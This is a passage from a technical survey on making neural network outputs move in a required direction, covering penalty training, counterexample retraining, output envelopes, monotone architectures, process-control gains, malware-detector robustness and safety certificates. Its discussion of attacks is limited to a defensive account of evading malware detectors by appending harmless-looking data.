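Local proofs are hard to combine into a global one. Suppose a model has ten inputs, and each proof covers a box one-fifth as wide as the valid range in every input. Covering the whole range takes 5¹⁰ boxes, or almost ten million. The Collins networks have at least 400 inputs, so covering their range this way is impossible in practice. A check that takes one applicant and changes only the income covers even less than a box, just a single line through the range.

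A verifier that works on the whole range can do better, because it splits the range only where its bounds are too loose. The 2026 competition included 12 properties of small control networks, with two to six inputs, that had to hold over the entire range of states. Three verifiers settled all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. These results show that whole-range proofs are realistic for small networks, although none of the properties was a direction requirement. For a credit model with few inputs, it makes sense to try the global check first and to use local checks only if the verifier can't settle it.

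## Training and repairing a network with penalties and counterexamples

When a verifier finds that a missed payment can lower an applicant's estimated risk, engineers can penalise slopes in the wrong direction during training, retrain the network on its counterexamples, or correct each output before anyone uses it. Only the last of these guarantees that the output will move in the right direction.

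### Penalties for wrong-way slopes

Ordinary training minimises the error on the examples. The penalty method adds a second term:

error + λ × average of max(0, −s · slope)

The average covers sampled points, and s is the required sign. A point adds nothing if its slope has the right sign, and adds more the steeper the slope is in the wrong direction. The weight λ sets how much accuracy training will give up to remove a reversal.

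Sill and Abu-Mostafa (1996), in *Monotonicity Hints*, used an early version of the penalty that compares outputs at pairs of inputs. They had 666 credit card applications, each described by six numbers. For each of the six, they generated 500 pairs of inputs that differed only in that number, and penalised the square of any output change in the wrong direction. They set the penalty's weight, λ, to 5,000, "somewhat arbitrarily". On applications held back from training, the network had an error rate of 21.8%, compared with 24.6% without the penalty and 23.4% with early stopping, a standard remedy for overfitting. Accuracy improved because much of what the penalty removed was the network's fit to noise.

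The typical (root-mean-square) wrong-way change on new pairs fell from about 7 percentage points to 0.4. As Sill later wrote, the method enforces monotonicity only approximately.

The data's owners had kept the meaning of the six numbers secret, so Sill and Abu-Mostafa took the required directions from a linear model fitted to the same data. This method is acceptable for improving accuracy but dangerous for setting a safety requirement. On the pneumonia records described earlier, it would probably have produced a requirement that asthma lower the risk of death.

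Most later versions penalise the slope directly, but they differ in where they check it. *WTNN* (2025), which models how long vehicles last, checks it at each vehicle's recorded missions. *GC-ART* (2026), which learns a curve that adjusts the brightness of pictures, compares neighbouring points on a grid of 32. A reversal in this curve would make some dark pixels brighter than light ones.

### Where to sample

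The running example shows why the choice of points matters. The network is f(x) = ReLU(x) + v ReLU(x − 3) with v = −2, and it has training examples at 0, 1, 2 and 3. Suppose the penalty is computed from the slope at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The slope is 1 at all three points whatever v is, so the penalty is always zero. Training therefore leaves v unchanged, and the output still falls above 3.

If the engineer samples evenly from 0 to 6 instead, half of the points lie above 3, where the slope is 1 + v = −1. The average penalty is now 0.5, and training raises v until it reaches −1. The output then rises to 3 and stays there. This removes the reversal, but the penalty is then zero and doesn't push v any higher, so f(5) is 3 even if the right answer is 5.

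The sampled points should therefore cover the whole valid range. *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov--Arnold Networks* (2026), which prices bonds that insure against catastrophes, defines the penalty as an average over every valid input. If a smooth network has a wrong slope at one point, it also has wrong slopes in a small region around it, so this average is zero only if the network has no reversals.

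But a training program can only estimate the average from samples. Liu and colleagues use 1,024 new points per step, so 10,000 steps would sample about ten million points. If a reversal occupies a millionth of the valid range, only about ten of those points will land in it.

Using the same points at every step is riskier, because the network can meet the requirement at those points but not between them. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026) saw this happen in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* when they trained a very flexible network with a fixed grid of 200 points. The penalty fell to zero while the output still moved the wrong way between grid points.

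Adding inputs makes any sample sparser. In a related test by Wiedemann and colleagues, which constrained curvature instead of direction, the worst violation grew about tenfold when they increased the number of inputs from two to three.

### How strongly to penalise

A penalty also has to compete with noise in the data. In the first section's noisy example, the instrument recorded 1 at x = 1 and 0.8 at x = 2. Let a and b be the network's outputs at these points. With a squared penalty, training minimises

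(a − 1)² + (b − 0.8)² + λ · max(0, a − b)²

At the minimum, the output still falls by

a − b = 0.2 / (1 + 2λ)

This is 0.067 for λ = 1 and 0.00002 for λ = 5,000, but never zero. If the penalty is λ · max(0, a − b), without the square, any λ of at least 0.2 makes both outputs exactly 0.9.

In a real network, nobody knows in advance how large the weight λ has to be, and too large a value reduces accuracy. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) reports that, in a model of a distillation process, a higher weight reduced violations of the physical constraints but increased the error. It also reports that the best weight varied from problem to problem. *DIM* (2025) adapts the weight during training. The weight of 10 in *GC-ART* was chosen by hand.

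Even an unsquared penalty can leave reversals behind. Once the network meets the requirement at the sampled points, the penalty has no gradient, and only the data affect the next step. If a falling output fits the data better, that step can bring the reversal back. The penalty then removes it, and this cycle can repeat until training stops.

Wiedemann and colleagues measured this drift with 100 noisy observations of a function that dips slightly in the middle. They required the network's output never to fall and trained it 100 times with an unsquared penalty. In 98 of the 100 trained networks, the output sloped downward at one or more of 10,000 test points.

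The remaining reversals were tiny, though. On average, they affected 0.6% of the test points, and the worst slope was about −0.0003. These add up to a fall of a few millionths, so nearly all of these networks would probably meet a requirement with a sensible tolerance. But in option pricing, the researchers' main application, even slight violations cause trouble because they imply prices that allow riskless profits.

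The proposed remedy is a second network, called a neural slack variable, which can only output positive numbers. Training pulls the first network's slope towards the second network's output. The two never match exactly, so the pull continues after the slope has become positive and keeps it from drifting back. All 100 networks trained this way passed the test. But in the curvature tests, the method left violations in every run with four or five inputs.

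### Retraining on counterexamples

Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, used a solver to find the reversals instead of sampling for them. Their tool, COMET, works as follows when the output must never fall:

1. Train the network in the usual way.
2. For each training record, have the solver find the lower input with the highest output and the higher input with the lowest output, if these break the requirement.
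3. Label these inputs, add them to the training data and train again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, such as 40.

The labels are partly guesswork, because nobody knows the right answers for these new inputs. For yes-or-no predictions, COMET copies the label of the original record. For numerical predictions, it labels the record and its counterexamples with the average of the network's outputs for them. In the running example, the worst counterexample for the record at x = 3 is x = 6, where the output is 0, so both inputs get the label 1.5. Training on these labels raises the output at 6 but also lowers the output at 3, which was correct.

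Retraining reduced counterexamples on test data by 62% on average. In one case it removed all 84, but in another 700 of 1,903 remained. Prediction error also fell on both datasets with numerical outputs. For Boston house prices, the mean squared error fell from 14.4 to 11.7 when the predicted price had to fall as crime rose. This result is an average over only three splits of the data, with a standard deviation of more than 2, so it is modest evidence of an improvement.

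Retraining can also break other properties that engineers have already checked. Wurm studies how hard it is to repair a network that has failed certification without invalidating the rest of its safety case. He places this problem in a complexity class that is probably well above the one for checking monotonicity.

### Correcting the output with an envelope

Sivaraman and colleagues get their guarantee from a separate step that leaves the weights alone. When the output must never fall, the system replaces f(x) with the upper envelope:

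F(x) = the largest f(x′) over all valid x′ ≤ x

Here x′ ≤ x means x′ is no higher than x in any input with a required direction and equal to x in all the others. When x rises, the maximum is taken over all the points it included before and some new ones, so it cannot fall. This holds for any f, however badly trained.

In the running example, the largest output up to x is x itself until x = 3, and stays at 3 after that. So on the valid range from 0 to 6,

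F(x) = min(x, 3)

The envelope also restores the first section's missing report at x = 5, because F(5) = 3 is above the wrapper's cut-off of 1.5.

The lower envelope, which is the smallest output over all higher inputs, is also monotone. In the running example it is 0 everywhere, because f(6) = 0. Sivaraman and colleagues use whichever envelope fits the training data better, which here is the upper one.

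With several directional inputs, the search has to vary all of them together. Suppose that searching along one input at a time finds a highest output of f(3, 3) = 10 for the point (3, 5), and finds f(1, 5) = 8 and f(7, 2) = 6 for the point (7, 5). Then (3, 5) is assigned 10 and (7, 5) only 8, so the output falls when the first input rises from 3 to 7 and the second stays at 5. A joint search for (7, 5) also covers (3, 3), so it returns at least 10.

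In tests on four datasets, the envelope barely changed accuracy, although between 1% and 99% of the test records had a counterexample before it was applied. Accuracy stayed at about 85% for predicting heart disease and 84% for predicting income. For predicting cars' fuel economy, the mean squared error was 9.33 without the envelope and between 9.19 and 9.63 with it, depending on which inputs had a required direction.

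The solver added a few seconds to each prediction, which is acceptable for a loan application but too slow for a car's camera. Searching for the worst violating pair anywhere in the valid range took 48 minutes, even though the network had only three layers of 12 units. Computing the envelope is quicker because x is already known, so the solver only has to find x′. Today's verifiers would probably be much faster at both tasks.

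Some requirements can be enforced without a solver. If the only directional input is the number of missed payments, from 0 to 24, the lender can run the network for every number from 0 up to the applicant's own and use the highest estimate. This takes at most 25 runs and works even if the lender cannot see the weights.

The upper envelope can also spread a mistake, because it keeps the higher output whenever two outputs contradict each other, whether or not the higher one is correct. Suppose the network wrongly gives an applicant with no missed payments a 90% risk of default. The envelope then gives that applicant a risk of at least 90% for every number of missed payments.

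### Reversed gains in process control

In a chemical plant, a reversed output can make a controller move a reading away from its target. The gain is the change in a reading per unit change in an input. Suppose opening a valve by one unit raises a reading by 2, so the true gain is +2, but the controller's network has learned a gain of −0.5. The target is 50 and the reading is 49.

The controller needs to raise the reading by 1. It divides 1 by −0.5 and closes the valve by 2 units. The reading falls by 4, to 45, and the error is now 5. The next correction closes the valve by another 10 units, and the error becomes 25. In general,

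new error = (1 − true gain / learned gain) × old error

With these gains the factor is 1 + 4 = 5 at every step, until the valve reaches its limit.

The sign of the learned gain matters more than its exact size. With a learned gain of +1.5, the factor is −1/3, so the error shrinks quickly although the gain is 25% too low. With the wrong sign, the factor is always above 1, so the error grows. Making the controller more cautious only slows this growth. If it makes a tenth of each calculated move, the error still grows by 40% per step.

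A gain close to zero is also dangerous, because the controller divides by it. With a learned gain of 0.01, the controller responds to an error of 1 with a move of 100 units. The repaired output min(x, 3) never falls, but its gain is zero above 3, so this kind of controller could not use it there. The learned gain therefore needs a minimum size as well as the right sign.

In *Training Feedforward Neural Networks with Gain Constraints*, Hartman (2000) constrained a network's gains during training. A patent abstract, *Method and apparatus for training a system model with gain constraints*, describes the general approach as minimising a combination of the data error and a constraint term, which keeps the gain "substantially" within bounds set by the user. Turner and Guiver, in *The State Space Bounded Derivative Network*, object that Hartman's method checks for reversed gains at only a tiny sample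 of possible inputs.

Their alternative is a network whose slope has a known minimum and maximum. For each input, the slope has the form

a + c₁ tanh(…) + … + cₙ tanh(…)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the slope is always at least a − (|c₁| + … + |cₙ|). Training keeps this lower bound above a chosen minimum. In the paper's one-input example, y = log(cosh x) + 1.1x, the slope is tanh x + 1.1, which always lies between 0.1 and 2.1. The bound holds for all inputs, including those far from the data. It can be lower than the true minimum slope, so training may rule out some safe networks.

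Both approaches reached industry, although most of the reports come from the companies that sold them. *Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control*, by Piche, Keeler and colleagues, describes a Pavilion Technologies controller on a Chevron polyethylene reactor in Texas. The controller halved the variance of the main quality measure and the average time to switch between products, and unscheduled shutdowns stopped. Pavilion had used the same kind of model in about 50 other applications but had only recently added Hartman's gain bounds, so these results don't show how much the bounds helped.

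Turner and Guiver, who worked for Pavilion's rival Aspentech, argued that ordinary neural networks should never control a plant directly. Pavilion's record makes "never" hard to defend. Turner and Guiver reported more than 30 uses of their own network in polymer production. SABIC, which ran one of the plants, confirmed faster transitions and less off-specification material but gave no figures.

Dow later used Aspentech's controller on a chain of seven reactors. According to *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control of an Industrial Polymerization Process* (2014), the controller had run continuously since October 2012. Dow's engineers trained the network on about 50,000 simulated cases and checked that its slopes had the same signs as those of their chemical model across the operating range. Temperature changes took two to seven days to affect the product's quality, so a controller with a reversed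 gain could have made several wrong moves before a laboratory result revealed the first.

### Comparing the options

Wiedemann and colleagues also ran their test on a network that is monotone by construction:

| Method | Runs without a reversal | Average error on the data | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 of 100 | 0.078 | 23 s |
| Penalty | 2 of 100 | 0.092 | 32 s |
| Neural slack variable | 100 of 100 | 0.096 | 45 s |
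| Monotone by construction | 100 of 100 | 0.085 | 28 s |

The unconstrained network's error is low partly because it fits the dip that the requirement forbids, so the low error is not an advantage. The network that is monotone by construction beat the network trained with the penalty on all three measures. This was a small problem with one input, and the ranking can change. With a more flexible main network, the slack variable method reached an error of 0.071, compared with 0.081 for the monotone design. The researchers still recommend building the property into the network where a suitable design exists, because passing a check at 10,000 points does not prove that the property holds everywhere.

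COMET's envelope does give a guarantee. In 2020, the full method was also more accurate than two monotone designs on the datasets with numerical outputs. For fuel economy with three directional inputs, its mean squared error was 8.8, compared with 10.1 and 13.3 for the other two. However, it needs a solver call for every prediction and, during retraining, solver calls for every training record in every round.

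*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026) argues that accuracy comparisons are fair only between models with the same guarantee. If a rule forbids reversals, a penalised network that still has some cannot be used, however accurate it is. Lenders can already build a fully monotone pipeline by feeding simple summaries, such as the highest balance in the past year, into decision trees with direction constraints. In Tan's tests on synthetic data, penalised networks still had reversals, while a network with the property built in had none. The built-in property also survives retraining, whereas a proof about a penalised network does not.

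A penalty is still useful when no monotone design suits the task, if the network is small enough for a verifier to check after training. *Physics-Constrained Taylor Neural Networks for Learning and Control of Dynamical Systems* (2024) presents both a penalty and a built-in constraint for networks that predict how a machine will move. The envelope suits a lender that bought a finished model and cannot retrain it.

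## Building networks whose outputs cannot reverse

Raising an input to a neural network can't lower its output if all the weights are non-negative and every activation function is non-decreasing. Engineers who build a network this way don't need a verifier to check that its output moves in the right direction, and they can retrain it without losing the guarantee. However, the simplest such network can't represent an output that rises and then levels off, so researchers have developed several designs that can.

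### Why non-negative weights are enough

*How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) traces the idea to work by Archer and Wang in 1993. The proof goes layer by layer, starting from the assumption that at least one input rises and none falls.

1. None of the numbers entering the first layer falls, because they are the inputs themselves.
2. If none of the numbers entering a layer falls, no unit's weighted sum falls, because the unit multiplies each number by a weight of at least 0.
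3. The activation function never falls as the sum rises, so no unit's output falls. These outputs are the numbers entering the next layer.

Repeating steps 2 and 3 up to the last layer shows that the network's output can't fall. The argument doesn't depend on the training data, so it also holds for inputs far outside that data.

Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021) point out in *Overestimation learning with guarantees* that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, the output of network k in the section on proofs always rises despite a weight of −2. To keep weights non-negative, the training program can adjust an unrestricted number v while the network uses v² or |v| as the weight. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (Bahmani, 2026) uses squares in a model of stress in stretched soft tissue. If the output must fall as an input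 rises, the engineer first reverses the sign of that input.

### Why ReLU units can't level off

A ReLU's slope goes from 0 to 1 as its input rises, so its graph only bends upwards. Adding such functions with non-negative weights, or passing the result through another ReLU, gives another function that only bends upwards. The whole network is therefore convex, meaning its slope along any line can increase but never decrease.

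The repaired output in the previous section, min(x, 3), has a slope of 1 up to x = 3 and 0 after that. No network with ReLU units and non-negative weights can come close to it on the range from 0 to 6. The value of a convex function at 3 is at most the average of its values at 0 and 6. If the network is never off by more than e, then

3 − e ≤ ((0 + e) + (3 + e)) / 2

so e is at least 0.75, however many units the network has. Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, give the example of √x between 0 and 1, which such a network must miss by at least 1/8 somewhere. In a credit model, risk might rise steeply with the first few missed payments and hardly at all after the tenth, and the network couldn't represent that either.

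These networks also can't approximate some convex functions. *On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) proves this for max(x, y), the larger of two inputs. In such a network, raising x adds at least as much to the output when y is high as when y is low. But raising x from 0 to 1 adds 1 to max(x, y) when y is 0, and nothing when y is 1.

### Units that bend the other way

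The running example can be written as

min(x, 3) = 3 − ReLU(3 − x)

At x = 1 this gives 3 − 2 = 1, and at x = 5 it gives 3 − 0 = 3. A reflected ReLU can compute the same function. It outputs −ReLU(−z), which is z when z is negative and 0 otherwise, so feeding it x − 3 and adding 3 gives min(x, 3). The weight on x is +1 and the reflected unit's output never decreases as its input increases, so the proof by layers still applies.

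Reflected units alone can only produce functions that bend downwards, but combining them with ordinary ReLU units removes this limit. For example, ReLU(min(x, 1)) is 0 for negative x, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. Multiplying x by a large number first makes the rise close to a step, and a sum of small steps can approximate any rising function of one input.

In 2023 Runje and Shankaranarayana built networks whose layers mix ReLU units, reflected ReLU units and bounded units, which level off at both ends. The engineer has to decide in advance how many units of each kind a layer gets. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, proved that the bounded units are unnecessary, because four layers that alternate between ReLU and reflected ReLU units can approximate any monotone function.

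They also proved that a ReLU network is monotone if all its weights are non-positive and it has an even number of layers. In 3 − ReLU(3 − x), for example, the weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so the two reversals cancel out. Four such layers are enough to approximate any monotone function, whereas ReLU networks with non-negative weights can only produce convex functions.

Networks with restricted signs can be hard to train, because with poorly chosen starting values whole layers output 0 and receive no gradient. Sartor and colleagues therefore let the weights take any sign. Their layer computes

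W⁺ · ReLU(x) + W⁻ · ReLU(−x) + b

where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. ReLU(−x) never rises as x rises, so multiplying it by a negative weight gives something that never falls. The sign of a weight no longer decides the direction of the output, only which way it bends. Two such layers with weights of 1 and −1 produce min(x, 3) for positive x: the first computes x − 3, and the second computes 3 − ReLU(3 − x).

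### Minimums, maximums and lookup tables

Sill had already found a design without the convexity problem in 1998. His network computes linear functions with non-negative weights, sorts them into groups, takes the maximum in each group and outputs the smallest of these maximums:

f(x) = min over groups (max over the group of w · x + b)

If none of the numbers in a set decreases, neither their maximum nor their minimum can decrease. With x in one group and the constant 3 in another, the network outputs min(x, 3). Sill proved that this design can approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded range. But for any given input, only one linear function determines the output, so training on that input adjusts only that function's weights. According to Tan, a smoothed version from 2024 solves this problem.

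A lattice is a lookup table that stores output values at points on a grid and interpolates between them. For two inputs between 0 and 1, with values a, b, c and d at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output is

f(x, y) = (1 − x)(1 − y)a + x(1 − y)b + (1 − x)y c + xy d

Its slope in x is (1 − y)(b − a) + y(d − c), which is never negative if b ≥ a and d ≥ c. Checking the direction therefore only requires comparing neighbouring table values. If the output may rise or fall with y, the engineer doesn't constrain how a compares with c or how b compares with d. A deep lattice network combines such tables with one-input curves and linear layers. According to *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (2021), lattices can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range if the grid is fine enough.

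A lattice's table grows exponentially with the number of inputs, though. Even with two grid points per input, 20 inputs require 2²⁰ values, about a million. Designers can instead use an ensemble of smaller lattices, as in the forecasting network in *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025).

### Limiting the slope and adding a line

Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, allow weights of both signs but limit how steep the network can be. They build a network g whose slope in every input stays between −λ and λ, and then add a linear term:

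f(x) = g(x) + λ · (sum of the inputs with a required direction)

The slope of f in each of those inputs is therefore between 0 and 2λ. The program limits the slope of g by scaling down the weights in each layer whenever the sum of their absolute values is too large.

ReLU units don't work well here. To produce min(x, 3) with λ = ½, g has to be 1.5 − ½|x − 3|, whose slope is at its limit on both sides of 3. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) notes that a ReLU network with limited weights can't fit |x| when the slope has to stay at the limit. The paper instead uses sorting units, which output small groups of numbers in order. Sorting x and −x gives |x|, because |x| is the larger of the two.

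The engineer has to choose λ, and f can't rise more steeply than 2λ. For inputs without a required direction, the slope must stay between −λ and λ. In return, the limit bounds how much a small measurement error can change the output. Nolte and colleagues prove that the design can approximate every monotone function within the slope limit for one way of scaling the weights, but they have no proof for the way that trained best.

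The monotone network was developed for LHCb, an experiment at the CERN particle physics laboratory that has to decide in real time which particle collisions to record from about 40 terabits of data per second. In a simplified version with two inputs, an ordinary network rejected particles that had travelled unusually far before decaying, because its output fell where it should have risen. These particles are among the most interesting. The monotone network kept them, but found a few percent fewer particles overall.

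### A curve on every connection

In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), each connection between units has its own adjustable curve instead of a single weight. Engineers can plot the curves to see how each input affects the next layer. Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, present a version that is monotone for all parameter values. Each unit computes

b + sum over inputs of (eᵘ · φ(xᵢ) + eᵛ · ReLU(xᵢ))

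where each input has its own u, v and curve φ. The multipliers eᵘ and eᵛ are always positive. A list of coefficients c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on determines φ, and φ rises if each coefficient is larger than the one before. The network ensures this by adding a positive amount each time:

c₂ = c₁ + exp(ω₂), c₃ = c₂ + exp(ω₃), …

Training can set ω to any value. A value of 0 raises the next coefficient by 1, and −5 raises it by only 0.007, which makes the curve almost flat. An earlier monotone KAN was guaranteed to be monotone only for some parameter values, so training had to keep moving the parameters back into the permitted set.

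### Inputs with no required direction

Most networks need a direction for only some inputs. In the design by Runje and Shankaranarayana, which *Data-driven particle dynamics* (2025) describes, the engineer gives each input a marker t. The first layer then replaces each weight w on that input with

- |w| if t = 1, so the output never falls as the input rises
- −|w| if t = −1, so the output never rises
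- w itself if there is no required direction.

All later layers have non-negative weights. The output can still fall and then rise as an unmarked input increases. For example, ReLU(T − 37) + ReLU(37 − T) has a negative weight only in the first layer, yet it is lowest at a body temperature T of 37 °C and rises on both sides.

The same trick works in general, because we can treat T and −T as separate inputs. Any change in temperature raises one input and lowers the other, so a network that is monotone in both can still give any two temperatures any outputs. Krasnov and colleagues prove a related result about networks that turn data into a list of features. Splitting each non-monotone feature into a rising part and a falling part at most doubles the number of features, and the new features still separate the same groups of data if those groups are ball-shaped.

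Constraining how the output responds to one input can fail to prevent reversals if another input is calculated from it. Suppose a credit model's estimate must never fall as debt rises, but the model also receives the ratio of debt to income, with no required direction. A rise in debt also raises the ratio, which can lower the estimate. *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* (Kriuk, 2026) therefore distinguishes reversals inside the model from reversals in the whole system, including the steps that prepare the model's inputs.

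### How many layers and units a monotone network needs

Daniels and Velikova proved in 2010 that networks of threshold units, which output 0 below a limit and 1 at or above it, can approximate any continuous monotone function with only non-negative weights. Their construction needs as many hidden layers as there are inputs. Mikulincer and Reichman showed that four layers in total are enough for any number of inputs.

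Two layers aren't enough, as a slightly extended version of their example shows. Suppose the output should be 0 at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and 1 at (1, 1). These values break no direction requirement, because neither (2, 0) nor (0, 2) is at least as high as (1, 1) in both inputs. The contributions of the units that are off at (0, 0) and on at (1, 1) must add up to 1. If such a unit has weights w₁ and w₂, then w₁ + w₂ reaches its limit. The larger of 2w₁ and 2w₂ is at least w₁ + w₂, so the unit is also on at (2, 0) or (0, 2). The outputs at those two points therefore add up to at least 1, although both should be 0.

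The four-layer network can exactly match n monotone records with d inputs each, using dn + 2n units. For 1,000 records with ten inputs each, that is 12,000 units. Some sets of records require at least n units in the first layer alone, whereas a deep network with unrestricted weights can match n records with a number of units that grows only as √n.

For some functions the gap is far larger. Mikulincer and Reichman constructed a monotone function that a network with unrestricted weights can approximate closely with a moderate number of units. To keep the error below ½ everywhere, a network with non-negative weights needs a number of units that grows exponentially with some power of the number of inputs. The proof builds on the result that some monotone functions require vastly larger logic circuits when NOT gates are forbidden. Negative weights play a similar role to NOT gates, because they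 let a network subtract intermediate results even when its final output never falls.

This is a worst case, and there is no particular reason to expect credit risk to resemble that function. The result also doesn't cover Nolte and colleagues' design, which has negative weights inside g.

### Accuracy

Sartor and colleagues compared several monotone designs. Their tests included COMPAS, the reoffending dataset from earlier sections, and fuel economy prediction. The fuel economy results are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

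| Design | COMPAS | Loan default | Fuel economy | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid units | 69.3% | 65.2% | 10.3 | 89% |
| Min-max network | 67.8% | 64.9% | 10.1 | 75% |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% | 13.3 | 86% |
| Mixed activations | 69.2% | 65.3% | 8.4 | 89% |
| Slope limit plus linear term | 69.3% | 65.4% | 7.6 | 90% |
| Weights of any sign (Sartor and colleagues) | 69.5% | 65.4% | 7.3 | 94% |

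On COMPAS and the loan data, the oldest and simplest design is within 0.2 percentage points of the best. The designs differ more on fuel economy, but that dataset has only 398 cars. The monotone KAN did about as well on COMPAS (69.6%) and the loan data (65.5%). Its error on fuel economy was 6.7, with a standard deviation of 4.2, which is too large to rank it against the others.

Monotone networks can also be very small. The network of Nolte and colleagues reached its COMPAS result with 37 parameters, while the certified network of Liu and colleagues used 23,112 and reached 68.8%. On chest X-rays, the Nolte network scored 70.0% and the Liu network 66.3%.

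These comparisons don't show how much the constraint reduces accuracy, because every network in them is monotone. Krasnov and colleagues did compare their network with an unconstrained KAN on artificial monotone functions. With six inputs, the median squared error was 0.05 for the monotone version and 16,063 for the unconstrained one. A gap that large is probably due more to poor training of the unconstrained network than to the benefits of monotonicity.

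There is better evidence from real credit data on decision trees than on networks. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) tested trees with and without direction constraints on five credit datasets. The constraints reduced the trees' ability to rank borrowers by at most 2.9%, and by only 0.1% to 0.2% on the two datasets with at least 100,000 records. The predicted probabilities sometimes worsened more, by over 10% on the Brier score. A lender choosing a monotone network should compare it with such trees, which *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) calls the de facto standard in credit modelling.

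### What a wrong direction costs

Section two described how a direction can be wrong for the data, as with asthma and pneumonia. Kriuk proved a simple limit on the accuracy that a direction requirement can cost, even a wrong one:

0 ≤ cost of the requirement ≤ loss from removing the input

A model that ignores an input never moves in the wrong direction when that input changes, so at worst, a direction requirement forces training to ignore the input. This happened in the pneumonia example, where requiring that asthma never lower the risk made the best fit give every patient a risk of 9.3%. This limit compares the best model that meets the requirement with the best model that ignores the input, so an imperfectly trained model can do worse.

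Kriuk tested this on 26,681 wildfire records, using trees to predict one of three levels of severity. The requirements set textbook directions for four weather inputs. For example, predicted severity must not fall as temperature rises. Without these requirements, the prediction moved against the textbook direction in about 48% of the tested changes, almost as often as it moved in the textbook direction. Enforcing the requirements lowered the F1 score, averaged over the three levels, by only 0.047.

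The requirements lowered the score only slightly because the model also knew each fire's latitude and longitude. The coordinates alone gave 93% of the full model's score, so the weather inputs added little. When Kriuk removed the coordinates, the same requirements lowered the score by 0.347. A small drop is therefore weak evidence that a required direction is right. Engineers should also train a model without the constrained inputs. If the requirement lowers the score nearly as much as removing those inputs does, the direction is probably wrong. If removing them barely lowers the score, the comparison can't show whether the direction is right.

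### Malware that hides behind harmless code

An attacker can try to get a malicious program past a malware detector by appending harmless-looking data that never runs, so that most of the detector's input looks harmless. This attack can be stopped by a direction requirement that adding content must never lower the estimated risk.

*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) tested this on MalConv, a network that reads the raw bytes of a program. Appending data let 95.4% of malicious files evade the ordinary network, but only 0.6% evaded a version with non-negative weights. The paper also tested a simpler model that looks for particular six-byte sequences. Appending the model's 41 most harmless-looking sequences let every malicious file evade it, but the attack never worked when the weights were non-negative.

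| Detector | Accuracy without attack | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% | 2.8% |
| MalConv, non-negative | 89.4% | 11.2% |
| Byte sequences | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Byte sequences, non-negative | 91.1% | 11.5% |

The direction guarantee made missed detections much more common without an attack. A detector with non-negative weights can't use signs that a program is harmless, so its cut-off is based on less information. Fleshman and colleagues consider this acceptable because, in security products, missing some malware is generally preferred to blocking legitimate programs. In spam filtering, appending four to seven common words had defeated the ordinary filters. With the guarantee, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 82.6% on one dataset and from 99.7% to 93.6% on another.

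An engineer can lose the guarantee before the data reach the network, which is how 0.6% of the files got through. MalConv fills short files to a fixed length with a padding symbol, and it had learned to count padding as slight evidence of malware. Appended data replaced some of the padding, so the attacker removed some of that evidence. *Mal2GCN* (2021) cites later studies that evaded the non-negative MalConv by appending data. Its own detector, which analyses how a program's functions call each other, fully resisted the attack only when both its parts had non-negative weights.

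### Covering a whole range with a few checks

Making a network monotone can reduce the computation needed to prove other guarantees. Gauffriau and colleagues wanted a network that never underestimates a quantity such as a vehicle's braking distance. Suppose the true distance rises with speed, and the network's estimate at 40 mph is at least the true distance at 45 mph. That single comparison proves the estimate is high enough at every speed in between, because the estimate can't fall below its value at 40 mph and the true distance can't exceed its value at 45 mph. The number of comparisons can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method suits problems with few inputs.

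Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, applied similar reasoning to control. They use a barrier certificate, a function that is low in every starting state and high in every unsafe state, and that the system can never push across a chosen boundary. For example, suppose the water level in a tank starts at 40 or less, is unsafe from 80, and changes each minute according to

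next level = 0.8 × level + inflow

with an inflow between 0 and 10. The certificate can be the level itself, with a boundary of 60. At a level of 60 and an inflow of 10, the next level is 58. Every lower level or inflow leads to a lower result, so this one calculation proves that the level never goes above 60.

For larger systems, a monotone network learns the certificate, and the program checks it at the corners of a limited number of boxes. Alavi and colleagues proved that if a certificate exists, a monotone one does too, as long as the system is monotone and any state at least as high as an unsafe one is also unsafe. They certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. Under mild assumptions about the boxes, the number of simulator runs grows only in proportion to the number of state variables.

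The method is valid only if the system is monotone, which it assumes from knowledge of the physics. It also needs an accurate simulator, and its search may end without a certificate. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026), by the same researchers, extends the method to systems whose parts are monotone even though the whole is not.

### A constant network also passes

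The main objection to all these designs is that they guarantee only the direction in which the output moves. A network whose weights are all zero gives the same output for every input, like the credit model that gives everyone a 10% risk, so its output never moves the wrong way. Engineers therefore still have to test for accuracy.

Some designs can also guarantee that the output rises at a minimum rate. In the design of Nolte and colleagues, multiplying the added inputs by λ + m instead of λ keeps the slope at or above m. This would suit the process controllers in the previous section, which divide by the slope, but it would be a mistake for a quantity that levels off.

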